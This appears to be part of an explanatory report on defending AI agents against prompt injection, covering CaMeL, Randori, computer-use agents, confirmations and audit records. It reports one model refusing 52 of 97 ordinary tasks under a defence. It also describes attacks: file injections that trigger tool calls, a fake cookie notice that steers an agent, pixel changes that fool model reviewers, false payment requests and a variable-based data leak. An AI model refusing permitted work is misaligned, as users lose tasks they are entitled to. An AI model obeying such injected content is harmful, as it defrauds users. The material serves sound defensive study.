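| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 7.2% |

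Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, possibly because it associated the test with attacks. On the other 45, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%. Stronger models generally lost less, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

The defence reduced GPT-5.5's performance by about 20 percentage points and prevented no attacks in this test. But the attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which people found successful injections against every leading model tested. The case for the defence therefore rests on attacks that the benchmark doesn't include. The researchers also ran the systems without security policies on individual values, so the tests measured protection against unwanted actions more than protection against false data in permitted actions.

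### Tasks that become harder

Most of the unfinished tasks failed because the privileged model had to write its whole program before seeing any data. If meeting notes refer to a second document, an ordinary agent can open it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for that. In some tests on industrial equipment, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for different ones. The agent that had delegated the work carried on without noticing, because its program didn't check the dates.

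Requests to follow instructions in a document are harder still, because the user has asked the assistant to act on untrusted text. Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent that lets the privileged model approve particular uses of untrusted data in advance. It completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Only two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded across three models. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Without advance approval, Randori blocked this attack but also couldn't complete the task when the file was genuine.

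CaMeL without policies failed when the user asked it to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could call any of the tools if the file asked for it, so an injection in the file could trigger a tool call without adding a step to the program.

The software that tracks untrusted or secret data can also contain mistakes. Suppose a program changes a variable only if an account balance is low. An unchanged variable then reveals that the balance is high, but CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when it changes. Garby and colleagues found that an attacker could use this gap to leak information. They used a computer-checked proof to rule out such gaps in the interpreter that runs Randori, though the proof assumes that developers label the data sources correctly.

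Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen need much longer programs, because the privileged model can't know what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model wrote programs with about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance when it had five attempts at each task and needed only one to succeed. With one attempt, the figure was 28%. The system used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

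An attacker can also exploit branches that the program already contains. Many of these programs include a step that closes cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice inside an advertisement. The agent followed its program exactly as written, but it took the notice for a real one, clicked on it and went to the attacker's site.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a defence that limits the websites and tools available to each branch and asks the user for security-critical values that no approved source can supply. This would keep the agent off unapproved sites, but it requires an approved list and more questions to the user. An attacker might still steer the agent to the wrong page on an approved site.

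Developers can instead accept a product that does less. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (described in Willison, 2025) proposes restricting agents so that they can't carry out arbitrary tasks. For example, an assistant that can read email but can't send anything can't forward the inbox to an attacker, though it could still give its user a false summary.

### A second source of evidence

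An operator can compare the model's answer with evidence from another source. This works best if the attacker doesn't control both sources. Foerster and colleagues tried two checks against false observations, one that compared the screenshot with the web page's code and one that asked other models to review the first model's answer. The code comparison stopped a fake cookie notice in simple advertisements, but not in ones where the attacker could also change the relevant code. Carefully altered pixels got past the model review, even when the researchers set it to raise many false alarms. Adding the model review increased token use to about 6.6 times that of an undefended agent.

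The clerk's phone call in the invoice example is a stronger check, because the sender of the email doesn't control the number on file. The call takes time, and it fails if the criminal has already changed that number. Similarly, a car could compare its camera's reading of a sign with a stored map. Maps go out of date, so the car also needs a rule for disagreements. If it always chooses the more cautious option, hiding a stop sign no longer works, but an attacker with a fake stop sign can still make it stop for no reason.

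### Confirmation and reversible actions

Asking the user to confirm an action can stop an attack that neither the model nor a detector noticed, but only if the user reads the request and can tell something is wrong. Willison warns that people who see too many requests start approving everything, and mentions a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while tired from jet lag. An assistant that asks 50 times a day would ask more than 18,000 times a year. If only one of those requests came from an attack, the user would have little reason to examine it more closely than the rest.

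Tallam and Miller suggest asking only when a mistake would matter:

- The assistant can read public or openly shared information after a basic check of where the data came from.
- It asks for a quick confirmation before using untrusted data to change something in the user's own files.
- It needs stronger approval, such as a second proof of identity, before it sends email, transfers money or does anything else that is irreversible or visible to outsiders.

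They don't report a test of this scheme on CaMeL, so its effect on security and completion rates is unknown. It would reduce the number of interruptions, but users may still approve a convincing fraud. Someone who believes a false notice of new bank details will confirm the payment, and a second proof of identity shows only that the right person approved it.

Making actions reversible gives people more time to notice a mistake. An assistant can save an email as a draft, move a file to a recycling folder instead of deleting it, or hold a payment to a new account for a day. That delay may be unacceptable for an urgent payment. It also doesn't help if the first sign of a problem is a supplier's complaint about a missing payment a month later. Some harm can't be reversed, such as a car crash or the release of confidential information.

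### Records for later discovery

A system like CaMeL can make an attack easier to investigate afterwards than an ordinary log of inputs and outputs would. Its program shows what the assistant planned before it read any untrusted text, and its interpreter tracks where each value came from. If the operator stores the program and the tracking data, investigators who learn that a web page was malicious can search for every action that used information from it. They can then cancel pending payments, warn the people affected and correct records that relied on the page.

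These records take up storage and raise the same privacy concerns as query logs. They also don't help until someone discovers that a source was malicious. If a false bank notice leads to a payment and nobody complains, the record will show an approved program that paid the account number in the email, just as it would for an honest notice.
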